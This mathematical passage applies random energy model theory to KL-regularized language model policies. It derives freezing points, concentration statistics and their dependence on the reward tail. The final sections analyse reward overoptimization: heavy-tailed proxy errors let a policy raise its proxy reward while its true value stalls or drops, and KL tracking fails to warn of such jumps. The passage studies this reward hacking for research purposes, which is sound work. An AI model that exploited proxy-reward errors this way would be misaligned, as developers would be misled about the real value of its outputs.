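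1. The difficulty is the factor 1/Sᵏ. Write it as an integral of t^(k−1)e^(−tS) over all positive t, divided by Γ(k). The gamma function Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(k) = (k−1)! for whole numbers.

2. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the weights are independent, so the average splits into factors. With ⟨·⟩ for the average over one weight,

   ⟨Y_k⟩ = (M/Γ(k)) ∫ t^(k−1) ⟨e^(−tx)⟩^(M−1) ⟨xᵏe^(−tx)⟩ dt.

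3. For large M only small t contributes. There ⟨e^(−tx)⟩^(M−1) is close to exp(−Mat^μ), with a = AΓ(1−μ)/μ, and ⟨xᵏe^(−tx)⟩ is close to AΓ(k−μ)t^(μ−k).

4. The remaining integral, of t^(μ−1)exp(−Mat^μ), equals 1/(μMa). Both M and A cancel.

The result is

⟨Y_k⟩ = Γ(k−μ) / (Γ(k)Γ(1−μ)),

which for whole k is the product (1−μ)(1−μ/2)…(1−μ/(k−1)). The mean participation ratio is therefore 1 − μ, rising in a straight line from 0 at the freezing point to 1 as λ goes to zero.

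The formula also gives the average entropy of the frozen policy, which is minus the derivative of Y_k with respect to k at k = 1. This average is ψ(1) − ψ(1−μ), where the digamma function ψ is the derivative of log Γ. With a uniform base policy, the KL divergence falls short of its maximum, log M, by this amount on average. The shortfall stays finite as M grows, so the leading-order formula, KL = log M, omits it.

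How the individual probabilities are spread follows from the density that Malatesta derives by comparing the weight of one output with the total weight of all the others. The expected number of outputs with a probability near w is proportional to w^(−μ−1)(1−w)^(μ−1). Integrating from w to 1 gives the expected number of outputs with a probability above w:

(sin(πμ)/(πμ)) × ((1−w)/w)^μ.

At most one output can have more than half of the probability, so at w = 1/2 the formula gives the chance that such an output exists, which is sin(πμ)/(πμ).

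*Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach* (Derrida and Mottishaw, 2014) gives the average probability of any pattern of repeats among several samples. Dividing the probabilities of successive patterns shows that, if n samples have produced D different outputs, the next sample is a new output with probability μD/n and repeats a given output seen k times with probability (k−μ)/n. The average number of different outputs among n samples therefore grows in proportion to n^μ.

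The table compares a policy just below the freezing point (μ = 0.9), one at half the freezing point and one far below it.

| In the limit of many outputs | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean participation ratio | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance that 10 samples are all the same | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Chance that one output has over half the probability | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Expected number of outputs above 1% | 6.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
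| Average total share of outputs below 1% | 62% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 9.8 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| Expected different outputs in 100 samples | 66 | 11 | 1.7 |

At μ = 0.1 the policy is close to deterministic. At μ = 0.5 one output is the clear favourite in about two thirds of cases, and about 40 outputs hold 99 per cent of the probability. At μ = 0.9 the policy meets the definition of condensation, because a handful of outputs keep shares above 1 per cent however large M becomes. But 62 per cent of the probability lies in outputs with shares below 1 per cent, and it takes roughly 10¹⁷ outputs to account for 99 per cent. Someone who drew a hundred samples would see 66 different outputs and would probably not describe the policy as collapsed.

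Derrida and Mottishaw point out that these formulas also hold for many other continuous distributions, with a different λ_c. They do not hold when the energies take only whole-number values, which happens when the reward is given in whole points.

### Why equally large problems concentrate differently

The mean reward and the KL divergence, relative to their maxima, become predictable as M grows. The participation ratio does not. The second moment that Derrida and Mottishaw give for Y is (1−μ)(3−2μ)/3, and subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of

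μ(1−μ)/3.

This doesn't depend on M. Physicists say Y is not self-averaging, meaning one very large sample can't replace an average over many samples. At μ = 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29, the same as for a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At μ = 0.9, the standard deviation of 0.17 is larger than the mean of 0.10.

Mézard and colleagues found that the density of Y vanishes faster than any power of Y near Y = 0 and, for every μ between 0 and 1, diverges in proportion to (1−Y)^(μ−1) near Y = 1. Some draws therefore produce an almost deterministic policy even at μ = 0.9, where the chance that one output has more than 90 per cent of the probability is about 1.5 per cent, by the formula for the expected number of outputs above w.

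Each prompt to a language model has its own outputs and rewards, so it corresponds to a separate draw. If the rewards behaved like independent Gaussians, a single value of λ would leave one prompt with a nearly deterministic answer and another with dozens of competing answers, even if both had the same number of outputs and spread of rewards. The KL divergence would be within a few nats of log M for both, so it would hardly distinguish them. The prompts would differ because of the gaps between their few best rewards, which σ and M determine only on average. Estimating μ from observed repeats therefore requires many prompts, however many samples one draws for each.

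Draws with more concentrated policies also tend to have a higher maximum of reward minus λ times KL, which equals λ log Z. This is because an outstanding best output raises both Y and log Z. Derrida and Mottishaw calculate that in the frozen phase the covariance of Y and log Z across draws is 1 − μ. Combined with their formula for the averages of powers of Z, this gives a correlation of 0.78 at μ = 0.5. For given σ and M, the prompts on which a KL-regularized policy can do unusually well therefore tend to be those on which it repeats outputs most often.

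### Slow convergence at realistic sizes

Wiese (2021) plots one simulated draw of M = 2²³ energies, about 8.4 million, in the review *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles*. The histogram follows the predicted parabola on a logarithmic scale and stops at −0.7736 and 0.8376, in units where the standard deviation σ is 0.147. These extremes are 5.25σ and 5.68σ from the mean, while the formula σ√(2 log M) gives 5.65σ.

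The agreement on the first side is partly luck, since the expected extreme for this M is only about 5.3σ. The two ends of the histogram act as two nearly independent problems with the same M and σ. Their best values differ by 0.43σ, or 2.4λ_c, which is ordinary for two Gumbel variables. The draw confirms the position of the edge and the size of the fluctuations around it, but it gives little information about how probability is shared. Measuring that requires the participation ratio over many draws.

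The edge formula omits log log M terms, which shrink very slowly relative to log M. For M = 2²⁰, about a million outputs, the expected maximum is about 4.9σ, 7 per cent below the formula's 5.27σ. The discrepancy falls to 1 per cent only at around 10⁷⁰ outputs. It would be 0.4 per cent for the roughly 10¹⁹⁵ typical passages of 500 letters.

The Gaussian density falls less steeply at the lower maximum of 4.8σ than at 5.27σ, so the gaps between the best rewards are about 10 per cent wider than λ_c, and the policy is somewhat more concentrated than the limit law predicts. Derrida and Mottishaw (2014) calculated the first correction to the average of Y_k for M = 2ᴺ, which is of order (log N)/N. At N = 20 and μ = 0.5, it raises the mean of Y from 0.50 to 0.54, and using the wider gaps in the limit law gives the same value. At μ = 0.1, it raises the mean from 0.90 to 0.91. At μ = 0.9, the correction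 is about 0.30, three times the limiting value of 0.10, so the expansion is useless that close to freezing. The entropy in the table has the same problem. At μ = 0.9, the limit law has an average entropy of 9.8 nats, and a million outputs allow at most 13.8, so the set is too small to contain the long tail of weak outputs that the law requires.

Near the freezing point, one can compute the mean of Y from the integral before any expansion, using the full Gaussian density instead of the exponential one. Derrida and Mottishaw give this integral for a version of the model in which the number of outputs fluctuates slightly, and they show that the fluctuation changes the free energy only by an exponentially small amount. For M = 2²⁰, evaluating the integral numerically at λ_c gives a mean Y of about 0.16, whereas the limit law gives zero. For the same M, the mean is of order 0.001 at 2λ_c and about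 0.54 at λ_c/2. It rises smoothly as λ decreases, with no kink at the freezing point. At λ_c the mean falls off only as 1/√(π log M), so even with 10¹⁹⁵ equally likely outputs it would be about 0.03.

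## How the tail of the reward distribution changes the transition

The Gaussian assumption enters the derivation of the freezing point only through the log-count s(r), the logarithm of the expected number of outputs with rewards near r. Bouchaud and Mézard solve the model for a family of distributions in which the probability of a reward above r falls, for large r, like

exp(−Br^δ),

where B and δ are positive constants. Gaussian rewards have δ = 2 and B = 1/(2σ²). Exponential rewards have δ = 1, and smaller values of δ give heavier tails, in which extreme rewards are less rare.

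With a uniform base policy and M independent rewards, the log-count is log M − Br^δ, apart from lower-order terms. It falls to zero at the edge

r_c = (log M / B)^(1/δ).

Close to the edge, the log-count is nearly linear in the reward, so for every δ the highest rewards form the same kind of Poisson process as in the Gaussian case, and the best reward follows the Gumbel distribution. The average gap between the two best rewards is the reciprocal of the slope, 1/(Bδr_c^(δ−1)). As M grows, this gap shrinks if δ is above 1, stays at 1/B if δ equals 1, and grows without limit if δ is below 1.

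The lower tail does not affect the transition. In Jana's example, the distribution is exponential on one side of zero and Gaussian on the other, and to leading order log Z depends only on the side with the high rewards. This leading-order term depends only on B and δ, so two distributions with the same B and δ freeze at the same point even if their densities differ in other ways.

The numerical examples in the rest of this section use M = e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³, roughly the number of typical passages of 110 letters. For tails of the form exp(−Br^δ), they use B = 1.

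### Tails lighter than exponential

For δ above 1 the argument for Gaussian rewards carries over. The reward level that dominates Z is the one where the slope Bδr^(δ−1) equals 1/λ. It rises continuously as λ falls, and it reaches the edge at

λ_c = 1/(Bδr_c^(δ−1)) = r_c/(δ log M).

The second form follows from Br_c^δ = log M. The edge r_c is 10 and the freezing point λ_c is 0.05 for δ = 2, and they are 3.16 and 0.0079 for δ = 4. The frozen phase is otherwise unchanged, with a mean participation ratio of 1 − λ/λ_c, as for Gaussian rewards.

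The approach to freezing does depend on δ. Inserting the dominant level into the log-count gives

KL = (λ_c/λ)^(δ/(δ−1)) log M,

in which the exponent is 2 for Gaussian rewards, 4/3 for δ = 4, 3 for δ = 1.5 and 11 for δ = 1.1. At twice the freezing point, the KL divergence is therefore 40 nats for δ = 4, 25 for δ = 2, 12.5 for δ = 1.5 and only 0.05 for δ = 1.1, out of a maximum of 100. Someone who tracks the KL divergence during training and finds that it has reached a quarter of log M can conclude that λ is twice λ_c only if the tail is Gaussian. With δ = 1.1, λ would be within 14 per cent of λ_c.

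*Limit theorems for sums of random exponentials* (Ben Arous, Bogachev and Molchanov, 2005) proves the corresponding results about Z. It studies the sum of exp(tX) over N independent copies of a random variable X as t and N both go to infinity. If X is the reward, t is 1/λ and N is the number of outputs, this sum is M times the partition sum. This sum is also the average total size of N colonies that grow at different random rates for a time t. After a long time, the few fastest-growing colonies make up most of the population.

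The two thresholds for Gaussian rewards extend to the whole class. Z divided by its expected value tends to 1 when λ is above λ_c, and its fluctuations are Gaussian when λ is above 2λ_c. Below 2λ_c, the suitably rescaled sum follows a stable law with exponent λ/λ_c. Stable laws are the possible limits for sums of many independent variables, and an exponent below 2 corresponds to terms so uneven that their variance is infinite.

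The theorems assume that the rewards are independent and identically distributed, and that minus the logarithm of the tail probability varies regularly with an index above 1. This means that doubling r multiplies it by a factor that tends to 2^δ, so a tail such as exp(−r² log r) qualifies along with the Gaussian. The stable laws need a slightly stronger smoothness condition. Exponential and heavier tails fall outside the theorems. (The λ in Ben Arous and colleagues is a growth rate for the number of terms and has nothing to do with a penalty coefficient.)

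### Exponential tails

At δ = 1 the edge is at log M/B, and the freezing point is

λ_c = 1/B,

whatever M is. In the example the edge is at 100 and λ_c is 1. The log-count is now a straight line, so adding r/λ to it gives another straight line. Its slope is negative for λ above λ_c, where outputs with ordinary rewards dominate Z, and positive for λ below λ_c, where the outputs at the edge do. Exactly at λ_c the line is flat, and every reward level between 0 and 100 contributes about equally.

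The policy therefore barely changes until λ is close to the freezing point λ_c. Tilting an exponential density gives another exponential density with a smaller rate, so for B = 1 the KL divergence above λ_c is 1/(λ−1) + log(1 − 1/λ). The divergence is 0.3 nats at λ = 2, 7.6 nats at λ = 1.1, about 45 nats at λ = 1 and about 99 nats at λ = 0.5. Relative to log M, both the KL divergence and the mean reward jump at λ_c as M grows. The participation ratio doesn't jump, because just below λ_c the probability is still spread over very many outputs. The mean participation ratio rises from zero as 1 − λ/λ_c, as it does for Gaussian rewards.

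*Exponential Random Energy Model* (Jana, 2005) proves that the transition occurs when the energies have a two-sided exponential distribution that does not depend on the number of spins N. For λ above 1, the Boltzmann distribution converges to the uniform distribution in the sense that, for any fixed K, the first K spins become equally likely to be in each of their 2ᴷ states. For λ below 1, the sorted probabilities converge to the Poisson–Dirichlet law with parameter λ. The proof is simpler than for Gaussian energies because the expected number of rewards above b + (N−1) log 2 is exactly e⁻ᵇ. The log log M corrections that slow convergence in the Gaussian case are absent.

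This example also shows that condensation at a fixed λ can occur without the standard deviation of the rewards growing with M. It requires only that the gap between the ordinary rewards and the best one grow in proportion to log M, which happens with an exponential tail even though the distribution stays the same.

### Heavier tails and the jump onto a few outputs

For δ below 1, the log-count falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The sum s(r) + r/λ is a convex curve, so its largest value on the interval from 0 to r_c lies at one of the two ends. At r = 0, where the ordinary outputs are, its value is log M. At the edge it is r_c/λ. The two are equal at

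λ_c = r_c/log M,

and here the policy switches from one end to the other.

With δ = 1/2 the edge is at 10,000 and λ_c is 100. At λ_c, the curve has a height of 100 at both ends and a minimum of 75 at r = 2,500, so outputs with rewards near 2,500 contribute about e²⁵ times less than those at either end. The policy therefore jumps from one end to the other as λ falls past λ_c. Its KL divergence from the base policy is less than 0.001 nats at λ = 120 and about 99 nats at λ = 80. Someone who lowered λ gradually while monitoring this KL divergence would get no warning of the jump.

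In the frozen phase the slope of the log-count at the edge again determines how probability is shared. For δ below 1 this slope is δ/λ_c, so the parameter of the Poisson–Dirichlet law is

μ = δλ/λ_c,

which is already below 1 when freezing starts. The mean participation ratio therefore jumps from 0 to 1 − δ at λ_c and rises from there to 1 as λ goes to zero. For δ = 1/2 it jumps to 0.5, and the policy just below its freezing point is as concentrated as a Gaussian policy at half its freezing point.

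The value of μ also implies that a few outputs hold most of the weight near the edge before the policy puts most of its total weight there. In the example, this holds for all λ below λ_c/δ = 200. At λ = 150, a few of the best outputs hold most of the weight near the edge, but the ordinary outputs together outweigh them by a factor of about e³³.

The exact value of λ at which the switch happens depends on the best reward in the particular draw. The standard deviation of that best reward is 1.28 times the average gap, or about 260 in the example, against a mean of about 10,000. Two prompts with the same reward distribution would therefore typically switch at values of λ that differ by a few per cent. Between those values, one policy would be indistinguishable from its base policy while the other would have collapsed.

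Bouchaud and Mézard call the transition first order for δ below 1 because the entropy jumps. Their replica calculation fails when δ is 1 or less, since the average of Z is infinite at low temperature for δ = 1 and at every temperature for smaller δ, so they count energy levels as Derrida did. Jana proves the formula for log Z for every positive δ, with the jump for δ below 1. The thesis misprints the threshold for δ above 1, and the 2005 paper has the correct exponent. Jana and Rao explain in *Large Deviations and Random Energy Models* that the heavier tails cause no difficulty because their proof only needs the exponential rate at which rewards become rare to increase with distance from the centre. The rate need not be a convex function of that distance.

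These proofs keep the freezing temperature fixed by making the scale of the distribution depend on N. For δ = 1/2, the rewards shrink in proportion to 1/N. The proofs cover log Z, and with it the jumps in mean reward and KL divergence. The jump of the participation ratio to 1 − δ comes from Bouchaud and Mézard's calculation, which is not a formal proof.

### Power-law rewards

Suppose now that the probability of a reward above r is r^(−a) for r above 1, where a is a positive constant. Bouchaud and Mézard place such variables in a different class of extreme value statistics and do not solve the case, but the comparison of two ends still works. The log-count log M − a log r is convex, and the best reward is of order M^(1/a), so the policy switches at about

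λ_c = M^(1/a)/log M.

For a = 3 and M = e¹⁰⁰, the best reward is about 3 × 10¹⁴ and λ_c is about 3 × 10¹². Both grow like a power of M, while for the tails exp(−Br^δ) they grow at most like a power of log M.

The gaps between the best rewards are now of the same order as the rewards themselves. The ratio of the second-best reward to the best is distributed like U^(1/a), with U uniform between 0 and 1, so for a = 3 the second-best reward is on average three quarters of the best. At the switch, λ is the best reward divided by log M. With log M = 100, a second-best reward that is a quarter lower than the best makes its output e²⁵ times less probable. In 87 per cent of draws the second-best output has less than a hundredth of the probability of the best, and this share tends to 100 per cent as M grows. The policy therefore condenses onto a single output immediately, and the participation ratio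 jumps from 0 to 1, which is also the limit of 1 − δ as δ goes to zero.

The freezing point is much less predictable than for the lighter tails, because the best reward is M^(1/a) times a random factor whose spread does not shrink as M grows. For a = 3, the freezing points of the middle 90 per cent of draws span a factor of nearly four.

The next table compares the tails at M = e¹⁰⁰. The mean participation ratio is the limit for large M.

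| Probability of a reward above r | Best reward, about | Freezing point λ_c | KL at 2λ_c (nats) | Mean Y just below λ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−r⁴) | 3.2 | 0.0079 | 40 | 0 |
| exp(−r²), Gaussian type | 10 | 0.05 | 25 | 0 |
| exp(−r), exponential | 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| exp(−√r) | 10,000 | 100 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |
| r⁻³, power law | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹² | practically 0 | 1 |

Developers usually keep the reward function and λ fixed, so it matters how λ_c changes with the number of outputs M alone. If log M grows from 100 to 450, the value for passages of 500 letters, λ_c falls from 0.05 to 0.024 in the Gaussian row, stays at 1 in the exponential row, and rises from 100 to 450 for exp(−√r). At any fixed λ, once M is large enough, a policy with Gaussian rewards is unfrozen and one with rewards heavier-tailed than exponential is frozen.

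These cases differ in whether the average of exp(R/λ) over the reward distribution is finite. If it is, Z converges to that average by the law of large numbers, and even the largest term's share of the total goes to zero. For the tails in the table with an infinite average, a few terms keep a nonvanishing share of the total, except in the exponential case at exactly λ = 1. Whether the average is finite also matters for true value when the heavy tail belongs to the error in a proxy reward.

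The standard deviation of the rewards is a poor predictor of the freezing point. With M = e¹⁰⁰ and a standard deviation of 1, Gaussian rewards freeze at λ = 0.071, exponential rewards freeze at λ = 1, and uniformly distributed rewards do not freeze at any practical λ. Estimating the freezing point for a real reward model therefore requires measuring the upper tail of its rewards.

### Rewards with a ceiling

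Many rewards are bounded, such as a score between 0 and 1. The low-temperature behaviour then depends on how many outputs have rewards just below the upper bound.

If rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected number of outputs within x of the ceiling is Mx. At a fixed λ, the tilted policy spreads over the outputs within about λ of the ceiling, or some 3 × 10⁴¹ of them at λ = 0.01. The KL divergence is log(1/λ) − 1, which is 3.6 nats at that λ, and the participation ratio is 1/(2Mλ). For a few outputs to dominate, λ has to be comparable to the spacing of the best rewards, which is 1/M, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Other smooth densities give other powers of 1/M. If the density falls linearly to zero at the ceiling, the number of outputs within x of it is proportional to Mx², and λ has to be about 1/√M, or 2 × 10⁻²².

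Even at such tiny values there is no freezing point. For uniform rewards the participation ratio depends only on the product Mλ when M is large, and integrating over the Poisson process of the best rewards gives a mean ratio of 0.05 at λ = 10/M, 0.44 at 1/M and 0.91 at 0.1/M. The change is spread gradually over a hundredfold range of λ, however large M becomes. Stretching the range of the rewards does not create a transition either. For energies spread uniformly between −N and N, Jana finds that the average of log Z, divided by N, is a straight line in 1/λ with no kink.

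A sharp transition returns if outputs become exponentially rare close to the ceiling. Ben Arous and colleagues cover this in the second case of their theorems, proving the same two thresholds and the same stable laws. Suppose the probability of a reward within x of the ceiling is exp(−1/x). With M = e¹⁰⁰, the best reward is 0.01 below the ceiling and the freezing point is at λ = 0.0001. The freezing point shrinks as 1/(log M)², so for 500-letter passages it would be about 0.000005. Ben Arous and colleagues find it surprising that bounded variables can lead to the stable laws, which usually arise from power-law tails.

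Cutting off a distribution can also produce a jump without condensation. Jana solves the model for exponential energies with a cutoff. In terms of rewards, suppose the tail is exp(−r) up to a ceiling of 60 and there are M = e¹⁰⁰ outputs. Without the ceiling, the best reward would be about 100. With it, the policy still leaves ordinary outputs when λ falls below 1, but it moves to those with rewards just under 60. There are about e⁴⁰ of these, and the policy spreads over them, so the KL divergence levels off near 60 nats instead of 100. A few outputs would dominate only at a λ of around e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A ceiling above 100 would make no difference, because a typical draw has no rewards that high.

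### Exact ties at the top

Rewards often take only a few values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If K outputs share the highest reward and have equal base probabilities, each has probability at most 1/K at every λ, and the participation ratio is also at most 1/K. If K grows with M, the policy never condenses, even as λ goes to zero. If a fraction q of all outputs have the top reward, the KL divergence is at most log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats when one output in a hundred is correct. The theorems of Ben Arous and colleagues don't cover this case because they assume that no reward equals the ceiling with positive probability.

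Whether outputs tie for the highest reward can depend on how hard the task is. Jana analyzes an example in which each of 2ᴺ states has a binomial random energy. This is like scoring each output on a checklist of N items, where the output satisfies each item independently with probability p and its reward is the number of items satisfied. The expected number of outputs with a perfect score is (2p)ᴺ, which grows without limit as N increases if p > 1/2 and goes to zero if p < 1/2. Jana proves that log Z has no transition when p ≥ 1/2 and has one at a positive temperature when p < 1/2.

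With 144 items, M is close to e¹⁰⁰. At p = 0.6, about 2.5 × 10¹¹ outputs have a perfect score, and as λ goes to zero the policy approaches a uniform distribution over them, with a KL divergence of 74 nats. At p = 0.4, there is probably no perfect output. The best outputs satisfy about 95 per cent of the items, and the policy freezes at λ = 0.30 items. Because scores are whole numbers, several outputs may tie for the best score even in the frozen phase.

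### Two kinds of output with Gaussian rewards

A jump can occur without a heavy tail. In *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model*, Molchanov and Panov (2018) consider a mixture in which each energy is drawn with equal probability from one of two Gaussian distributions with different means and widths. They cite a theorem by Grabchak and Molchanov that log Z is, to leading order, the larger of the values it would have for the energies from each Gaussian alone.

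Suppose that, among e¹⁰⁰ outputs, half have rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and half have rewards with mean −12 and standard deviation 2. The second group might consist of unusual answers that a reward model usually scores low, but erratically. The best reward is about 14.14 in the first group and about −12 + 2 × 14.14 ≈ 16.3 in the second. For large λ the policy puts nearly all its probability on the first group, since nearly all outputs in the second have much lower rewards. This is still true at λ = 0.141, the second group's own freezing point. As λ falls further, the two groups reach equal weight at λ = 0.122, where the policy jumps from the unfrozen first group to the frozen second one. The mean reward goes from 8.2 to 16.3, the KL divergence from 34 nats to about 100, and the participation ratio from practically zero to an average of 0.14.

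In such mixtures, as λ falls, Z can stop following its expected value before the policy freezes. Molchanov and Panov prove that the law of large numbers for Z holds in this example down to λ = 0.125, slightly above the jump. If the second group has a mean of −15 instead, the law holds only down to λ = 0.1. The best reward in the second group is then only 13.3, so the policy never moves to that group and freezes in the first group at λ = 0.071. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.071, rare draws in which the second group has an exceptionally high reward dominate the expected value of Z, while in a typical draw the policy still spreads over an enormous number of outputs.

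## Predictions for true value as the KL penalty shrinks

Developers train against a reward they can compute, which seldom matches exactly what they want. Let U be this proxy reward, V the true value of an output, and X the error, so that U = V + X. The tilted policy depends only on U, so the formulas for random rewards give its freezing point, KL divergence and participation ratio from the distribution of U. Its average V also depends on how much of a high U comes from V.

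In the worked examples below, M outputs have equal base probabilities, and M is e¹⁰⁰ unless stated otherwise. Except where a source is named, the examples are illustrative calculations from the formulas for independent rewards, not published results.

### Gaussian value and Gaussian error

Suppose V and X are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. U is then Gaussian with variance σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X², and the policy freezes at λ_c = σ_U/√(2 log M). Among outputs with the same U, V accounts on average for a fraction σ_V²/σ_U² of it. Multiplying the mean proxy reward by this fraction gives the average V of the policy:

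- σ_V²/λ for λ above λ_c,
- σ_V²√(2 log M)/σ_U for λ below λ_c.

With σ_V = σ_X = 1, the freezing point is λ = 0.1. As λ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the average V rises from 5 to 10, the average U from 10 to 20, and the KL divergence from 25 to 100 nats. Below 0.1, all three are constant to leading order. The highest V among the outputs is about 14.1, so a policy condensed onto a few outputs obtains about 71 per cent of the maximum true value.

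The formula for the average of V, σ_V²/λ, does not include the size of the proxy's error. The weight exp(U/λ) is the product of exp(V/λ) and exp(X/λ), and when V and X are independent, the second factor cancels from the average of V. At λ = 0.2, the average V is 5 whether the proxy is perfect or has an error with σ_X = 1, but the error raises the KL divergence from 12.5 to 25 nats. The policy therefore reaches its limit of log M nats at a larger λ. With a perfect proxy, it would freeze at λ = 0.071, with V at 14.1.

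At temperatures above the freezing point, the average V at a given KL divergence is σ_V²√(2 KL)/σ_U. This growth matches the first part of a pattern seen in experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the pattern for a policy that maximizes a proxy within a KL budget K, where true reward at first grows like √K and then falls once K exceeds some value. In the Gaussian example, true value grows the same way and reaches a ceiling at K = log M, but it doesn't fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reported the pattern, also found no fall in a model with independent noise. In that model, optimization increases true reward and noise in proportion to their variances, so true reward should always rise with the proxy. The measurements showed it falling, so independent Gaussian noise can't be the whole explanation.

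Freezing makes the true value less predictable. Among outputs with the same U, V has a standard deviation of σ_Vσ_X/σ_U, or 0.71 in the example. An unfrozen policy averages this variation over a very large number of outputs, but a frozen one averages it over a few. The standard deviation of a frozen policy's average V across prompts is therefore about 0.71 times the square root of the mean participation ratio. At λ = 0.05 this standard deviation is 0.5, which is small compared with the average V of 10.

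Whether this policy improves on the base policy also depends on how one counts the KL divergence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* scores a policy by its true value minus λ times the KL divergence. Above λ_c this score is (σ_V² − σ_X²)/(2λ), and the base policy's score is zero. The score is therefore zero if V and the error have equal variance and negative if the error's variance is larger, even though the average V has risen.

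### An error with a heavy tail

Now let X be a positive error, independent of V, that exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), while V is still Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A typical error is small and the average is 2, but as in the earlier example with this tail, the largest of e¹⁰⁰ values is about 10,000, and the policy jumps to the few highest rewards at λ = 100. Adding V hardly changes this, because V never exceeds about 14.

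For λ above 100, the average V is 1/λ, or at most 0.01. Below 100, the policy concentrates on the outputs with the largest errors. These errors are about 200 apart, so a difference of 1 or 2 in V almost never affects which output has the highest U, and the winning outputs are nearly random with respect to V. Across prompts, V averages 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.71 just below the jump and 1 as λ goes to zero, so about half of all prompts have a lower true value than under the base policy. No λ gives a real gain in average V, although outputs with a V of 14 exist.

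The scale of the error matters as well as its tail. Suppose every error is a thousandth as large. The largest is then about 10 among e¹⁰⁰ outputs, less than the best V. To find out where the policy goes, count the outputs near each pair of values (v, x). Their number is roughly M exp(−v²/2 − √(1000x)), and the policy moves to the pair with the largest product of number and weight, among pairs that a typical draw contains. The results depend strongly on the number of outputs:

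| log M | λ at which the policy jumps to large errors | Average V just above the jump | Average V just below the jump | Best V available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no jump; freezes at 0.071 | – | – | 14.1 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 450 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 30 |

With e¹⁰⁰ outputs the heavy tail does no harm, and the frozen policy reaches a V of about 14. With e⁴⁵⁰ outputs, roughly the number of typical 500-letter passages, the largest error is about 200 and V ends at 1.1. In the last two rows V rises as λ falls and then drops by half, so an independent error with a heavy tail can reproduce both the rise and the fall seen in experiments. For a tail exp(−Bx^δ) with δ below 1, V drops at the jump from σ_V²/λ_c to about δσ_V²/λ_c, and δ is 1/2 here.

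### Light-tailed rewards without an upper limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects true value when the reward contains errors, and they allowed unbounded rewards. By their Theorem 4, the average V of the tilted policy goes to infinity as λ goes to zero if U has a continuous distribution, V is unbounded, and V and X are independent and both have light tails. The independence condition appears in the heading above the theorem and in the discussion, but not in the theorem's statement.

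The last step of the printed proof assumes the infinite limit it is meant to prove. A direct argument uses independence to cancel the factor exp(X/λ), so the tilted distribution of V is the same as if the policy had optimized V alone. As λ goes to zero, the average of this distribution tends to the upper limit of V, which is infinite. This argument requires exp(U/λ) to have a finite average for every λ. However, the paper's definition counts an exponential tail exp(−Bx) as light, and with such a tail the average is infinite for λ below 1/B, so no optimal policy exists for those λ.

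The theorem has no freezing point because a continuous, unbounded reward always has some probability above any level, so the policy can keep moving to higher rewards as λ falls. This corresponds to infinite M in the formula λ_c = σ_U/√(2 log M), which gives λ_c = 0. With finitely many outputs, the policy reaches the highest available reward at a positive λ, and the true value has a ceiling of σ_V²√(2 log M)/σ_U instead of growing arbitrarily large.

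This ceiling rises very slowly with M. In the Gaussian example, M has to grow from e¹⁰⁰ to e⁴⁰⁰ to double the ceiling from 10 to 20. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences for the reward models they examined at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. With 10²⁰⁰⁰ equally likely outputs and independent Gaussian V and X, each with standard deviation 1, the ceiling would be 68 and the freezing point 0.015.

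### Heavy-tailed rewards and the price of a nat

Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for heavy-tailed distributions, which they define as those with tails heavier than every exponential. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof constructs it in three steps.

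1. Choose a high level t and a constant c, and raise the probability of exceeding t from its tiny original value to c/t. Scale all values above t by the same factor, and likewise all values below it.

2. The mean rises by at least about c, because a probability of c/t has moved to values above t.

3. The KL divergence is about (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy tail log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

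For the tail exp(−√x), putting a probability of 10⁻⁷ on values above 10⁸ adds 10 to the mean and only 0.001 nats to the KL divergence. With only e¹⁰⁰ outputs, a reward near 10⁸ is unlikely to exist. The way to add 10 with the least KL divergence is then to put a probability of 0.001 on an output with a reward of 10,000, which adds 0.09 nats. Moving probability to the best output, whose reward is r_c, raises the mean reward by at most roughly r_c/log M per nat. This rate is the freezing point of the heavy-tailed model, λ_c = r_c/log M. When λ is above λ_c, the added penalty outweighs the gain in reward, whereas no finite λ is large enough for this in the unbounded case.

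Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, where a policy generates text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Under Theorem 2, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the mean of a light-tailed quantity. If V is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, K nats can move its mean by at most √(2K), or about 0.42 for 0.09 nats. Together the theorems imply that if U is heavy-tailed and V light-tailed, some policies have a very high proxy reward and almost the same true value as the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that measures become unreliable when people target them. None of the three theorems assumes that V and X are independent. At low KL, the bound on V prevents a large loss as well as a large gain.

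A model with a finite context window has a finite set of inputs, so its rewards are bounded and cannot technically be heavy-tailed, as the paper notes in a footnote. The paper treats a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. For a finite set, the freezing point makes this criterion quantitative, since an error tail is heavy enough to matter at a given λ if the largest error exceeds about λ log M.

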